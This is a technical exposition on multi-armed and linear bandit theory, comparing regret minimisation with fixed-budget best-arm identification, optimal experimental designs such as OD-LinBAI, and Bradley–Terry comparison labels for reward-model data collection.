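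$$\mathbb{E}[\text{simple regret}] \ge \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\varepsilon(T)},$$

where Δ is the smallest gap and D is a constant that doesn't depend on T. If ε(T) = log T, the right-hand side is a power of 1/T. Since regret never exceeds T, the theorem also implies that no learner's simple regret can shrink faster than exponentially for every ordering.

The reason is bad luck early on. Suppose the best arm pays 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise. Its first m payoffs are all 0 with probability $(1-\mu)^m$. A learner with logarithmic regret on every problem has to give up on such an arm after about log T tries, because on some other problem the arm really does pay nothing. It therefore abandons the best arm with a probability that shrinks only like a power of 1/T. A learner that tries each of K arms T/K times would need T/K zeros in a row to be fooled in this way, which is exponentially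 unlikely. (The full proof considers runs in which the best and the worst arm both pay nothing, so the learner can't tell them apart.)

### Directions that a low-regret learner barely measures

A reward model's accuracy across many responses depends on the whole design matrix. On the unit sphere, an arm's squared component perpendicular to $\theta^*$ is at most twice its regret, because

$$1-(x^\top\theta^*)^2 \le 2\,(1-x^\top\theta^*).$$

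If a learner has cumulative regret $R_T$, the squared components of its queries in the d − 1 perpendicular directions therefore sum to at most $2R_T$. The smallest eigenvalue of the design matrix, which measures how much the learner has queried its least-explored direction, is then at most $\lambda + 2R_T/(d-1)$. When regret is of order d√T, this bound is of order √T. Spreading the queries evenly would make the eigenvalue about T/d.

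Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) prove in *Exploration in Linear Bandits with Rich Action Sets* that, for any algorithm with expected regret of order √T, the smallest eigenvalue of the expected design matrix is eventually at least a constant times √T. Their theorem covers action sets that are spheres, ellipsoids or other surfaces that look like an ellipsoid near the best arm.

The proof compares the true weights with weights moved a distance α along the least-explored direction. If α is about $T^{-1/4}$, the arms that were nearly optimal before the move are no longer nearly optimal after it. A low-regret learner must choose different arms in the two cases, so it must be able to distinguish them from its labels. The information available for distinguishing them is $\frac12\alpha^2$ times the smallest eigenvalue, so that eigenvalue must be at least of order $1/\alpha^2 = \sqrt T$. In simulations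 on the sphere with Thompson sampling, another low-regret algorithm, the smallest eigenvalue grew slightly faster than √T.

So the learner never ignores the least-explored direction, but it measures that direction slowly. The error in $\hat\theta$ shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ for evenly spread queries, so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels instead of four. *Tangential Randomization in Linear Bandits (TRAiL)* (2024) also finds that, in linear bandits with infinitely many arms, a learner with regret of the best possible order cannot learn the weights too fast or too slowly.

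Fan, Tan and Wei (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB*, work out the design matrix itself when the arms fill the unit ball and $\theta^*$ has length 1. For large T, one eigenvalue is close to T and its eigenvector lines up with $\theta^*$. The others are all close to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\beta^2T}{d+1}}.$$

With two features, T = 10,000 and β = 5.8, this is about 470. The table compares LinUCB with a learner that makes half its queries along $\theta^*$ and half perpendicular to it. At the end, each recommends the arm that points along its estimate of $\theta^*$.

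| | Even split | LinUCB |
|---|---|---|
| Design matrix, along $\theta^*$ | 5,001 | about 9,530 |
| Design matrix, across $\theta^*$ | 5,001 | about 470 |
| Unscaled width across $\theta^*$ | 0.014 | 0.046 |
| Cumulative regret | 5,000 | about 240 |
| Expected simple regret | 0.0001 | about 0.001 |

LinUCB's cumulative regret is about twenty times lower, but its simple regret is about ten times higher. An even split would have measured the perpendicular direction equally well with about 950 labels. (The LinUCB figures are rough, because the formula is a limit for large T and the theorem assumes a larger radius than 5.8. The regret of 240 is still far below the guaranteed 6,800, so the regret bound is a poor guide to what LinUCB actually does here.)

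Exploring first and exploiting later doesn't avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for ellipsoids explores for a while and then commits to one arm. Each exploratory query adds a roughly constant amount of regret, so the algorithm can make only about d√T of them while keeping its regret at order d√T. The rest of its data is noisy measurements of a single arm.

### Four responses and 10,000 labels

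With separate arms, a low-regret learner measures the bad ones even less. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues analyse a version of UCB for K separate arms with noise scale 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, it tries an arm with gap Δ at most

$$3 + \frac{16}{\Delta^2}\log\frac{2K}{\Delta\delta}$$

times, however long it runs. For the four responses A to D from the first example, with δ = 5%, this allows at most 84 labels for B, 68 for C and 13 for D. Out of 10,000 labels, at least 9,835 go to A.

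These data are weak evidence about the order of B and C. The feature difference between them, (0.5, −0.8), is nearly perpendicular to A's features, (1, 1), so the thousands of labels on A hardly help to estimate their reward difference. Even if B, C and D receive as many labels as the guarantee allows, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.15, while the true difference is 0.1. A reward model fitted to these data would order B and C correctly only about three times in four. With 2,500 labels on each response, the standard error would be 0.02, and the model would almost certainly order them correctly.

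Collecting a million more labels wouldn't change this, because almost all of them would go to A. The limits stay constant because the learner accepts a 5% chance of failure, and if it fails, its regret could grow forever. To keep expected regret low over T queries, it would set the failure probability δ to 1/T, and the limits would then grow like log T. Banerjee and colleagues cite a theorem of Lattimore and Szepesvári that, for separate arms, the smallest eigenvalue of a good regret minimiser's expected design matrix must also grow at least like log T.

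So a regret minimiser would fill a preference dataset with good responses and measure the differences among the mediocre ones poorly. Such data are adequate for finding A, but not for training a reward model that must score all four responses.

This may well not apply to a real project, which has thousands of prompts instead of one. The best responses to different prompts have different features, so even a learner that shows only the best response to each prompt may cover many directions. Fan and colleagues simulated LinUCB on the MovieLens film ratings, with a random selection of films to choose from in each round, and the smallest eigenvalue grew in proportion to T. Low regret and informative data were compatible because the available films kept changing, which led LinUCB to choose films with varied features.

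How far this applies to language models depends on what good responses have in common. Suppose every good response is polite. A learner that shows only good responses can't separate the value of politeness from the value of anything else those responses all share, however many prompts it uses. Its reward model may then give a rude response a very inaccurate score, and a language model could well produce such a response during training.

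### When users live with the answers

Minimizing regret is the right goal when the people who provide the labels are also affected by the responses, as users are when a deployed assistant learns from their ratings. The same was true of patients in the medical trial from the first section. Banerjee and colleagues make a similar point about recommendation systems and advertising, where deliberately showing people poor options is often undesirable.

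Often both kinds of regret matter. If the learner collects T labels from users and then serves its recommendation N more times, the total loss is

$$R_T + N \times (\text{simple regret}).$$

With the figures in the table, the even split loses about 5,000 + 0.0001N and LinUCB about 240 + 0.001N. LinUCB is better until N reaches roughly five million, about 500 times the number of labels. With paid labellers the first term drops out, and the even split is better for any N. (When users see two responses at a time, regret needs a different definition, which comes with comparison labels.)

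Sometimes a learner can serve its users well and still learn enough to group them correctly. Banerjee and colleagues consider many users who fall into a few groups, each with its own weights. An optimistic learner serves each user separately for T rounds, never showing a response just to explore, and then a central program groups users with similar estimated weights. The grouping is correct with high probability if the groups' weights differ by more than an amount that shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$. This result relies on a curved set of arms and on the assumption that the eigenvalue bound holds in individual runs as well as on average.

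## How reliably can the best response be found with a fixed number of labels?

When labellers are paid, regret during data collection doesn't matter, so a learner can use its T labels on whichever questions best separate the top response from the rest. Labels here are still noisy scores, and recommending any arm other than the best counts as an error.

### Dropping arms one at a time

When K arms share no features, a label on one arm gives no information about the others. With T labels in total, the learner could try each arm T/K times and recommend the one with the highest average, but many of those labels would go to arms that look unlikely to be the best after a few tries.

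Successive Rejects, which Audibert, Bubeck and Munos proposed in 2010, has K − 1 phases. In each phase it tries every surviving arm equally often and then drops the arm with the lowest average so far. It sets the length of every phase in advance. According to *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023), by the end of the phase with j survivors each of them has received about

$$\frac{T}{j\,\overline{\log}K}\ \text{ labels}, \qquad \overline{\log}K = \frac12+\sum_{i=2}^K\frac1i.$$

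With the four responses A to D and T = 100, each response gets 16 labels before the first rejection. The remaining three get 5 more each, and the last two get another 10 each. Each of the last two then has 31 labels, compared with 25 under equal sampling. This relative gain grows with K. With 50 responses, each of the last two gets about an eighth of the budget rather than a fiftieth.

Sequential Halving, which Karnin, Koren and Somekh proposed in 2013, divides the labels equally among about log₂ K rounds and drops the worse half of the arms after each round. In the example, it tries each response 12 times, drops two, and tries the other two 25 times each. The original version ranks the arms using only the current round's labels, so here its final comparison is no more precise than under equal sampling. The version in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*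 (2015) keeps the earlier labels, so each of the last two responses has 37 labels.

The error probability depends on the gaps. Number the arms from best to worst, so that $\Delta_2 \le \dots \le \Delta_K$, and set $\Delta_1 = \Delta_2$. Theorists summarise the difficulty of a problem with two quantities:

$$H_1 = \sum_{i=1}^K\frac{1}{\Delta_i^2}, \qquad H_2 = \max_{2\le i\le K}\frac{i}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

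(Some papers leave out the first term of $H_1$, which changes it by at most a factor of two.) $H_2$ is never larger than $H_1$, and $H_1$ is at most $\overline{\log}K$ times $H_2$. For noise of scale R, the error probability of Successive Rejects is at most

$$\frac{K(K-1)}{2}\exp\Big(-\frac{T-K}{4R^2\,\overline{\log}(K)\,H_2}\Big).$$

The proof shows where $H_2$ comes from. When $i$ arms survive, at least one has true rank $i$ or worse. The algorithm can drop the best arm in this phase only if this lower-ranked arm has an average at least as high. Both arms have about $T/(i\,\overline{\log}K)$ labels, so the probability of this is exponentially small in $T\Delta_i^2/i$. The risk of dropping the best arm is greatest in the phase where $\Delta_i^2/i$ is smallest, and $H_2$ is the reciprocal of that smallest value.

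For A to D, $H_1$ is 2.99 and $H_2$ is 2.48, and with R = 1, about 80 labels guarantee an error probability below 5%. Without A, the learner has to distinguish B from C, whose rewards differ by only 0.1, so $H_2$ rises to 200 and the same guarantee requires about 4,400 labels.

*Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (Khair and Komiyama, 2026) compares how fast the error of Successive Rejects shrinks with the best rate any adaptive algorithm could achieve. Both rates are for the worst problem, relative to $H_1$, when the noise is Gaussian and T is large. As K grows, Successive Rejects approaches a quarter of the best possible rate, so on its worst problems it needs about four times as many labels to reach the same very small error. Most of this loss comes from the schedule. Making each surviving arm's total number of labels proportional to $s/(s-1)^2$ when s arms remain, instead of $1/s$,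 gives more labels to the final comparisons and raises the rate to at least 11/12 of the best possible.

That result holds as the number of labels grows without limit, but the new schedule can do worse with a realistic number. Khair and Komiyama simulated twelve problems 10,000 times each, and their schedule had the lower error rate on ten of them. On 31 arms with average payoffs taken from film ratings, the error rate fell from 24.9% to 18.3%. On one problem with 40 arms, it rose from 5.0% to 15.9% because the new schedule rejected its first arm after 27 labels per arm instead of 53.

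### The price of not knowing how hard the problem is

The guarantee for Successive Rejects has a factor of about log K in the exponent's denominator. For years many researchers expected a better algorithm to remove it, because the corresponding bounds for fixed confidence have no such factor when the permitted error is small. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that no algorithm can remove it on every problem. For every strategy, some problem satisfies

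$$P(\text{error}) \ge \frac16\exp\Big(-\frac{400\,T}{H_1\log K}\Big).$$

The construction uses K problems with yes/no rewards. In the first, arm 1 returns yes with probability 1/2, and every other arm k returns yes with probability $1/2 - g_k$, where $g_k = k/(4K)$. Every other problem i differs from the first only in arm i, which returns yes with probability $1/2 + g_i$ and is therefore the best arm.

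Suppose the learner faces the first problem and tries arm i about $t_i$ times. If $t_i$ is too small, the same payoffs could easily occur in problem i, where the learner would then wrongly recommend arm 1. The probability of this mistake is roughly exponential in $-t_ig_i^2$. For the error on problem i to shrink like $\exp(-T/H_1)$, where $H_1$ is the value for problem i, arm i needs a share of the budget proportional to $1/(g_i^2H_1)$. With these gaps, that share is at least 1/(2i).

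The shares add up to about half of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K, which grows like log K. Since the learner must divide a single budget among the arms, at least one arm gets less than its share by a factor of order log K. If the learner knew which problem it might be facing, it could give that arm its full share, so the logarithmic factor comes from having to prepare for easy and hard problems at once.

If the learner knows an upper bound $a$ on $H_1$, another algorithm by Audibert, Bubeck and Munos avoids this difficulty. Its error probability is at most $2TK\exp(-(T-K)/(18a))$, with no logarithm in the exponent. But nobody running a labelling project knows the gaps before collecting labels, and the guarantee is weak if $a$ is far too large.

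The logarithm is unavoidable only in the worst case. *On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) contrasts the proof, which uses just K problems, with lower bounds that hold for every problem in a model. Carpentier and Locatelli show that the construction gives no logarithm if the gaps grow more slowly than $\sqrt{k}$, because all K problems are then about equally hard. Their paper leaves open whether some algorithm can avoid the logarithm on such problems. The theorem also requires a very large budget, at least about 19 million labels for 50 arms, so it describes how fast errors vanish with very large budgets and does not apply to a contract for 10,000 comparisons.

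### When the best question is about a bad response

With unrelated arms, the learner stops asking about an arm once it is clearly bad. With features this can be a serious mistake. Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014), in *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, give an example that in two dimensions has the arms

$$x_1=(1,0),\qquad x_2=(0,1),\qquad x_3=(\cos 0.01,\ \sin 0.01),$$

and weights $\theta^*=(2,0)$. The rewards are 2, 0 and 1.9999. Arm $x_2$ is hopeless, and the learner has to choose between two arms that point in almost the same direction.

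The difference $x_1-x_3$ is about (0.00005, −0.01), nearly parallel to $x_2$, so whether $x_1$ beats $x_3$ depends almost entirely on the second weight. A label on $x_2$ measures that weight directly, whereas a label on $x_3$ measures it multiplied by 0.01 and mixed with the first weight, with just as much noise. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the learner needs the following numbers of labels to order the two good arms correctly 95% of the time.

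| Where the labels go | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Half to $x_1$, half to $x_3$ | about 1.1 billion |
| Half to $x_1$, half to $x_2$ | about 54,000 |
| 0.5% to $x_1$, the rest to $x_2$ | about 27,000 |

A low-regret learner would soon stop sampling $x_2$ and have to compare the two good arms directly. Similarly, two excellent answers to a prompt may differ only in how much they hedge, and scoring a terrible answer that hedges a great deal may take the fewest labels to learn how hedging affects the score.

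This depends heavily on the linear model. The 27,000 labels on $x_2$ determine the order of $x_1$ and $x_3$ only if the second feature has exactly the same effect on a bad response as on a good one. If hedging improves good answers and makes no difference to bad ones, the learner will precisely estimate its effect on bad answers, which doesn't determine the order of $x_1$ and $x_3$. The gap between them is also tiny, so recommending $x_3$ would add little simple regret.

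### Choosing the proportions before the labels arrive

Statisticians have studied this kind of allocation for decades under the name of experimental design. A design π gives each arm i a share $\pi_i$ of the labels, and the shares add up to 1. Write $x_i$ for the features of arm i and

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i\pi_i\,x_ix_i^\top$$

for the design matrix per label. With T labels and noise variance 1, the variance of the predicted reward of x is $\|x\|^2_{V(\pi)^{-1}}/T$. (Least squares here has no penalty λ.) Three designs matter for finding the best arm:

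- A G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance over the arms, $\max_i\|x_i\|^2_{V(\pi)^{-1}}$.
- A D-optimal design maximises $\det V(\pi)$, which minimises the volume of the confidence ellipsoid.
- An XY-optimal design minimises the largest variance over all differences between arms, $\max_{i,j}\|x_i-x_j\|^2_{V(\pi)^{-1}}$.

By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem of 1960, a design is G-optimal exactly when it is D-optimal, provided the arms span all d dimensions, and its largest variance is then exactly d. The theorem also guarantees that some optimal design uses at most d(d + 1)/2 arms, however many are available.

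Most of the proof fits in a paragraph. For any design, the average of the variances, weighted by the shares, is

$$\sum_i\pi_i\,\|x_i\|^2_{V(\pi)^{-1}} = \operatorname{tr}\big(V(\pi)^{-1}V(\pi)\big) = d,$$

so the largest variance is at least d. Now shift a small share of the labels to arm i, taking it proportionally from all the arms. The logarithm of the determinant changes at the rate $\|x_i\|^2_{V(\pi)^{-1}}-d$. At a D-optimal design no such shift can increase the determinant, so no arm has a variance above d. The converse holds because the log-determinant is concave.

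For the four responses A to D, the optimal design gives 41% of the labels to A, 41% to D, 18% to C and none to B. The prediction variance is 2/T for A, C and D and 0.5/T for B. D, the worst response, gets as many labels as A, the best, because its feature vector is long and points in a useful direction.

Finding the best arm requires accurate estimates of the differences between arms, so the XY-optimal design suits the task better. The width of a difference is at most twice the largest width of a single arm, so a G-optimal design keeps the variance of every difference to at most 4d/T. Soare and colleagues note that an XY design can still be arbitrarily better. Yang and Tan, whose algorithm comes next, prefer the G-optimal design because it can be computed with a guarantee, while the general XY problem has only heuristic solutions.

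An even better design would also take the gaps into account. Soare and colleagues describe an oracle that knows $\theta^*$ and minimises the largest value of $\|x^*-x\|^2_{V(\pi)^{-1}}/\Delta(x)^2$ over the other arms x, where Δ(x) is the gap of x. The oracle needs precise estimates only for the close competitors. Their example with d features adds the remaining coordinate axes as further worthless arms. The oracle still needs about 27,000 labels for any d. The G-optimal design spreads its labels evenly over the d axes, so it needs about 27,000d, or 270,000 for d = 10.

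Real learners don't know the gaps, but they can estimate them in stages. XY-Adaptive, the algorithm that Soare and colleagues propose, uses an XY design in each phase, drops the arms that some other arm clearly beats, and then chooses the next design to estimate the differences that remain. Because the queries within a phase don't depend on that phase's labels, the narrow fixed-design interval applies. In simulations at 95% confidence with 2 to 10 features, XY-Adaptive needed close to the same number of labels as the oracle, while the fixed G and XY designs needed more labels as the number of features grew. A version that updated after every label had to use the wider adaptive interval and did no better than the fixed designs.

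### OD-LinBAI

XY-Adaptive decides for itself when to stop. Yang and Tan (2021), in *Minimax Optimal Fixed-Budget Best Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, designed an algorithm for the case where T is fixed. They call it OD-LinBAI, for "Optimal Design-based Linear Best Arm Identification". It has ⌈log₂ d⌉ phases, where the brackets mean rounding up, and each phase gets about m labels:

$$m = \frac{T-\min\big(K,\tfrac{d(d+1)}{2}\big)-\sum_{r=1}^{\lceil\log_2d\rceil-1}\lceil d/2^r\rceil}{\lceil\log_2 d\rceil}.$$

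The subtracted terms set a few labels aside for rounding. Phase r works as follows.

1. Find the subspace that the surviving arms span, and rewrite their features in coordinates for that subspace. Its dimension $d_r$ is at most the number of survivors.
2. Compute a G-optimal design for the survivors. In the first phase, use one with at most d(d + 1)/2 arms.
3. Query each surviving arm i a total of $\lceil\pi_im\rceil$ times.
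4. Fit the weights by least squares to this phase's labels alone, and predict the reward of every survivor.
5. Keep the ⌈d/2^r⌉ arms with the highest predictions and drop the rest.

With 50 arms and 8 features, the number of surviving arms falls from 50 to 4, then 2, then 1. Discarding the earlier labels lets the algorithm keep using the fixed-design interval.

For noise of scale 1, Yang and Tan prove that

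$$P(\text{error}) \le \Big(\frac{4K}{d}+3\log_2d\Big)\exp\Big(-\frac{m}{32H_{2,\text{lin}}}\Big), \qquad H_{2,\text{lin}} = \max_{2\le i\le d}\frac{i}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

$H_{2,\text{lin}}$ is $H_2$ restricted to the top d arms. The other K − d arms affect only the factor in front, so even thousands of extra candidates matter little.

The proof first compares the best arm with a single other arm, i. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the difference between their estimated values has variance at most $4d_r/m$, so arm i's estimate exceeds the best arm's with probability at most $\exp(-m\Delta_i^2/(8d_r))$. This bound holds for every arm i, including those the learner never queried, and K doesn't appear in it.

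The algorithm drops the best arm in the first phase only if at least d/2 arms overtake it. At most about d/4 of these can come from the top d/4, so at least another d/4 must come from further down, each with a gap of at least roughly $\Delta_{d/4}$. The expected number of these lower-ranked arms that overtake the best arm is at most K times the probability that one arm with that gap does so. By Markov's inequality, dividing this by d/4 bounds the probability that at least d/4 of them do, which gives the term 4K/d. Later phases have at most d/2 arms, so arms ranked below d no longer matter.

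How much the features help depends on how K compares with d. Four responses to one prompt span at most four dimensions, even if each feature vector has 768 entries. If the four vectors are linearly independent, as they almost certainly are with so many entries, the G-optimal design is uniform, the least-squares predictions are plain averages, and OD-LinBAI becomes Sequential Halving, which doesn't use the features. The features save labels when there are many more candidates than dimensions, or when different prompts share the same weights. But the theorem only covers finding the best arm in a single list. If that list contained responses to 10,000 prompts, the algorithm would find the one best response across all of them, which isn't useful when we need the best response to each prompt.

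OD-LinBAI also does poorly on the example of the two nearly parallel arms, because it queries only the arms it hasn't eliminated. With ten features and eleven arms, only $x_1$ and the arm nearly parallel to it remain in the last phase, so the algorithm has to compare them directly. That phase alone needs about a billion labels, while a single G-optimal design with no elimination would need 270,000 in total. XY-Adaptive avoids this problem because it can query any arm, including those it has eliminated.

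### The bound in numbers

Suppose K = 50, d = 8, every gap is 0.2, the noise scale is 1 and the permitted error is 5%. Then $H_{2,\text{lin}} = 8/0.04 = 200$, and the factor in front is 25 + 9 = 34. The bound falls to 5% when

$$m = 32\times200\times\log\frac{34}{0.05} \approx 41{,}700.$$

There are three phases, so with the labels for rounding T is about 125,000, or 2,500 labels for each candidate.

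That is far more than necessary. Much of the excess comes from the last step of the proof, which replaces a separate bound for each phase with the worst case over all ranks up to d. Keeping the separate bounds reduces the requirement to about 28,000 labels. Using a single G-optimal design without elimination reduces it further, to about 11,000. The chance that this design ranks any particular arm above the best one is at most exp(−T/1600), so with 11,000 labels the total over 49 competitors is at most about 5%.

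| Guarantee | Labels for 5% error |
|---|---|
| Yang and Tan's theorem | 125,000 |
| The same proof, phase by phase | 28,000 |
| One G-optimal design, no elimination | 11,000 |
| Equal sampling, ignoring the features | 34,000 |

Equal gaps are the worst case for elimination, because no arm is easy to drop. Elimination should help when one competitor is close and the others are far behind, but even then the theorem's exponent is better than that of a single G-optimal design only if d is above 48.

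Actual error rates are lower than any of these bounds. Yang and Tan simulated 50 arms with two features, with 48 of them almost tied for second place. OD-LinBAI made an error in 7.8% of runs with 50 labels and in 2.3% with 100. In a typical draw of those arms, the second-best arm is about 0.17 behind the best, and the theorem would require around 17,000 labels to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%. The bound therefore overstates the number of labels needed by a factor of roughly 200, and a project that used it to set a budget would spend nearly all its money on unnecessary labels.

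Under the theorem, halving the gaps quadruples the required number of labels, and doubling the number of features from 8 to 16 multiplies it by about 2.5. Going from 50 candidates to 5,000 raises it only from 125,000 to about 208,000, whereas with unrelated arms it would grow more than a hundredfold. These ratios are more believable than the totals, but they also describe a bound, and a particular set of arms may behave differently.

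If labellers answer a yes/no question such as "Is this response acceptable?", the noise scale is at most 1/2. This reduces the 32 in the exponent to 8 and the number of labels required from 125,000 to about 31,000. The gap of 0.2 is then a difference in the probability of a yes, for example between responses that 70% and 50% of labellers accept, and that probability has to be linear in the features.

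If the gap of 0.2 is on the reward scale of a logistic model, binary labels are much worse. The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so a reward gap of 0.2 becomes a probability gap of at most 0.05. The requirement grows by a factor of sixteen, to about 500,000 labels. (That is only a rough figure, since the theorem doesn't cover probabilities that bend with the reward. Comparisons between two responses bring in the same curve and need their own analysis.)

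### How close OD-LinBAI is to the best possible

Yang and Tan also prove a lower bound. They take d arms along the coordinate axes, give the other K − d arms zero features, and tell the learner that no reward is negative. The learner gains nothing from querying the zero arms, so it faces d unrelated arms, and Carpentier and Locatelli's theorem applies with d in place of K. With $H_{1,\text{lin}}$ for the sum of $1/\Delta_i^2$ over the top d arms, every algorithm has some problem on which

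$$P(\text{error}) \ge \frac16\exp\Big(-\frac{2700\,T}{H_{1,\text{lin}}\log_2d}\Big).$$

The exponent in the upper bound for OD-LinBAI is roughly $T/(32H_{2,\text{lin}}\log_2d)$. It has the same form as the exponent in the lower bound, and on the hardest problems the two hardness quantities are of the same order. In that sense OD-LinBAI is minimax optimal up to constants, meaning that no algorithm has a better worst case except by a constant factor in the exponent. But when all gaps are equal, the two exponents differ by a factor of 2,700 × 32 = 86,400, so the theorems don't rule out an algorithm that needs that many times fewer labels. For unrelated Gaussian arms, Khair and Komiyama's bounds are within 9% of each other.

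Yang and Tan compare their guarantee with those of several earlier algorithms. Leaving out constants, the table shows what determines the error exponent when all gaps equal Δ.

| Algorithm | Exponent | What the learner must know |
|---|---|---|
| OD-LinBAI | $T\Delta^2/(d\log d)$ | Nothing about the gaps |
| GSE | $T\Delta^2/(d\log K)$ | Nothing about the gaps |
| BayesGap | $T\Delta^2/K$ | $H_1$ |
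| Peace | $T\Delta^2/(d\log^2d)$, for K = d unrelated arms | How hard the closest arms are to tell apart |

BayesGap, by Hoffman, Shahriari and de Freitas (2014), treats the weights as a draw from a known Gaussian distribution and repeatedly queries where the gaps are uncertain. Its exponent avoids the logarithm because the algorithm takes $H_1$ as an input, but $H_1$ sums over all K arms. With 50 arms and 8 features, this gives a factor of K = 50, compared with d log₂ d = 24 for OD-LinBAI. With 20 arms, BayesGap would have the slightly better exponent if $H_1$ were known. A version that estimates $H_1$ as it runs works reasonably well in simulations but has no proven guarantee.

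Peace, by Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2020), bases its design on the geometry of the whole set of arms. This can help when many arms are similar, but two almost identical arms can make its error bound useless. GSE, by Azizi, Kveton and Ghavamzadeh (2022), also eliminates arms in phases. It halves the number of remaining arms in each phase, so K arms take about log₂ K phases instead of log₂ d. For 50 arms and 8 features, that is 6 phases instead of 3. GSE also handles generalised linear models, including logistic ones, so it may suit yes/no labels better than its exponent suggests.

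OD-LinBAI's practical advantage may be speed. With 15 features and 32,768 random arms, Yang and Tan's implementation took 0.4 seconds, while GSE took 31 seconds and BayesGap about 15 minutes. Peace took over two minutes with only 64 arms. Yang and Tan designed OD-LinBAI and ran all these comparisons themselves, though they gave Peace an advantage by allowing it fractional queries.

### Why fixed confidence has a cleaner theory

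If the learner may decide when to stop, a single algorithm can be optimal on every problem, at least as the permitted error δ goes to zero. For unrelated arms, Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop (2016) achieves this. After each label, it computes the query proportions that would be optimal if its current estimates were exact, then chooses the next query to bring its actual proportions closer to them. As the estimates converge, the proportions approach those of an oracle that knew the rewards. Jedra and Proutiere's Lazy Track-and-Stop (2020) does the same for linear arms.

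Misleading early labels may lead the same strategy to collect labels in the wrong proportions. A fixed-confidence learner can correct this by collecting more labels, and such runs are rare enough that they hardly affect its average label count. A fixed-budget learner may run out of labels before it can correct the proportions. These rare runs matter more with a fixed budget because the error probability depends entirely on how often runs end in error.

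In *On the Existence of a Complexity in Fixed Budget Bandit Identification*, Degenne (2023) precisely defines the "complexity" from the first section. The complexity would be a number for each problem such that no algorithm in a given class has an error that shrinks faster than $\exp(-T/\text{complexity})$, and one algorithm in the class achieves that rate on every problem. He proves that if the class includes all designs with fixed proportions, this rate could only be that of the best such design for each problem. He also shows that no algorithm achieves this rate on every best-arm identification problem, whether there are many arms or just two arms with yes/no payoffs.

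With two arms, not knowing the success rates makes little difference. If the rates are 90% and 50%, the best fixed split gives 46% of the labels to the better arm, and if they are 50% and 10%, it gives 54%. A learner that doesn't know the rates can't start with the right split in both cases. But an equal split gives an error exponent less than 1% below the best in either case, which is negligible for a labelling project. With many arms, not knowing the rates can matter more, since the gap between a learner's performance and what it could achieve if it knew the rewards may grow like log K, where K is the number of arms.

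In practice the two kinds of algorithm perform similarly. Yang and Tan removed the stopping rule from Lazy Track-and-Stop and ran it with a fixed budget on the set of arms with many near-ties. With 10 arms and 100 labels, its error rate was 0.9%, against 1.3% for OD-LinBAI. With 50 arms and 100 labels, its error rate was 3.2%, against 2.3% for OD-LinBAI. Lazy Track-and-Stop tended to have the lower error rate when there were many labels per arm. Nobody has proved that it is close to optimal with a fixed budget.

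Bian and Tan's *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) adds a constraint to the fixed-budget linear problem. The learner looks for the arm with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the constraint, as a developer might look for the most helpful response among those that are safe enough. The optimality in the title concerns the exponential rate at which the error probability falls as T goes to infinity, so it doesn't determine how many labels a project needs to find the best of 50 responses.

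## What changes when the label is a comparison instead of a score?

Most of the theorems so far assume that each label is a noisy score whose average is linear in the features. A labeller who picks the better of two responses gives only a yes or a no, and the chance of a yes follows the logistic curve instead of a straight line. Much of the linear theory still applies, but the bounds gain a factor that can be very large because the curve is flat at its ends.

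### What a comparison measures

Let $y_t = 1$ if the labeller prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

$$y_t = \sigma(z_t^\top\theta^*) + \eta_t,$$

where the noise $\eta_t$ has mean zero and a scale of at most 1/2. Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, use this to treat comparisons as a generalised linear bandit, in which the expected payoff is a known increasing function of a linear score. The arms are the feature differences z.

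Those arms can only come from responses to the same prompt, because a labeller can't judge whether a poem answers one request better than a tax calculation answers another. Anything that depends only on the prompt cancels in z. If the third feature is the length of the prompt, the third entry of every z is zero, and we can't tell whether that feature's weight is 5 or −5, however many labels we collect. More generally, the probabilities don't change if we add the same constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, and this constant can differ between prompts.

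A reward model fitted to comparisons can rank the responses to a prompt, but the labels alone can't show whether one prompt received better answers than another, or whether the best response is good enough to send. With shared weights, the model can compare responses across prompts when the difference of their feature vectors is a linear combination of queried z's. That comparison depends entirely on the linear assumption, because labellers never compared responses to different prompts.

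Das and colleagues make $\theta^*$ identifiable by assuming that its entries sum to zero. This works for a single prompt whose responses each have their own weight, because the labels leave only one additive constant undetermined. The assumption is less natural for features taken from a language model. If the available z's span all d dimensions, the labels identify $\theta^*$ without it. If the z's leave two or more directions undetermined, one equation isn't enough.

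### Fitting the weights

Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the weights that make the observed labels most probable, or equivalently minimise the log-loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^T\Big[y_t\log\sigma(z_t^\top\theta) + (1-y_t)\log\big(1-\sigma(z_t^\top\theta)\big)\Big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_t\big(y_t-\sigma(z_t^\top\hat\theta)\big)z_t = 0$. Unlike ridge regression, this has no closed-form solution, but the loss is convex, so standard algorithms find the minimum. However, the minimum may lie at infinity. If ten labellers all prefer A to D and the learner has no other data, increasing the estimated reward difference between A and D always improves the fit. Das and colleagues avoid this by limiting the length of the weight vector to at most $S$. A ridge penalty also prevents it.

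The second derivative of the loss, plus λI, is the weighted design matrix:

$$H_T(\theta) = \lambda I + \sum_{t=1}^T\sigma'(z_t^\top\theta)\,z_tz_t^\top, \qquad \sigma'(w) = \sigma(w)\big(1-\sigma(w)\big).$$

It differs from V only in that each query is weighted by the slope of the logistic curve, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, at its reward difference. Where the curve is flat, changing the reward barely changes the probability, so a label carries less information. The label's variance is also $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, so labels there are less noisy, which makes up for part of the loss. A label's information is the squared slope divided by the variance, which equals the slope.

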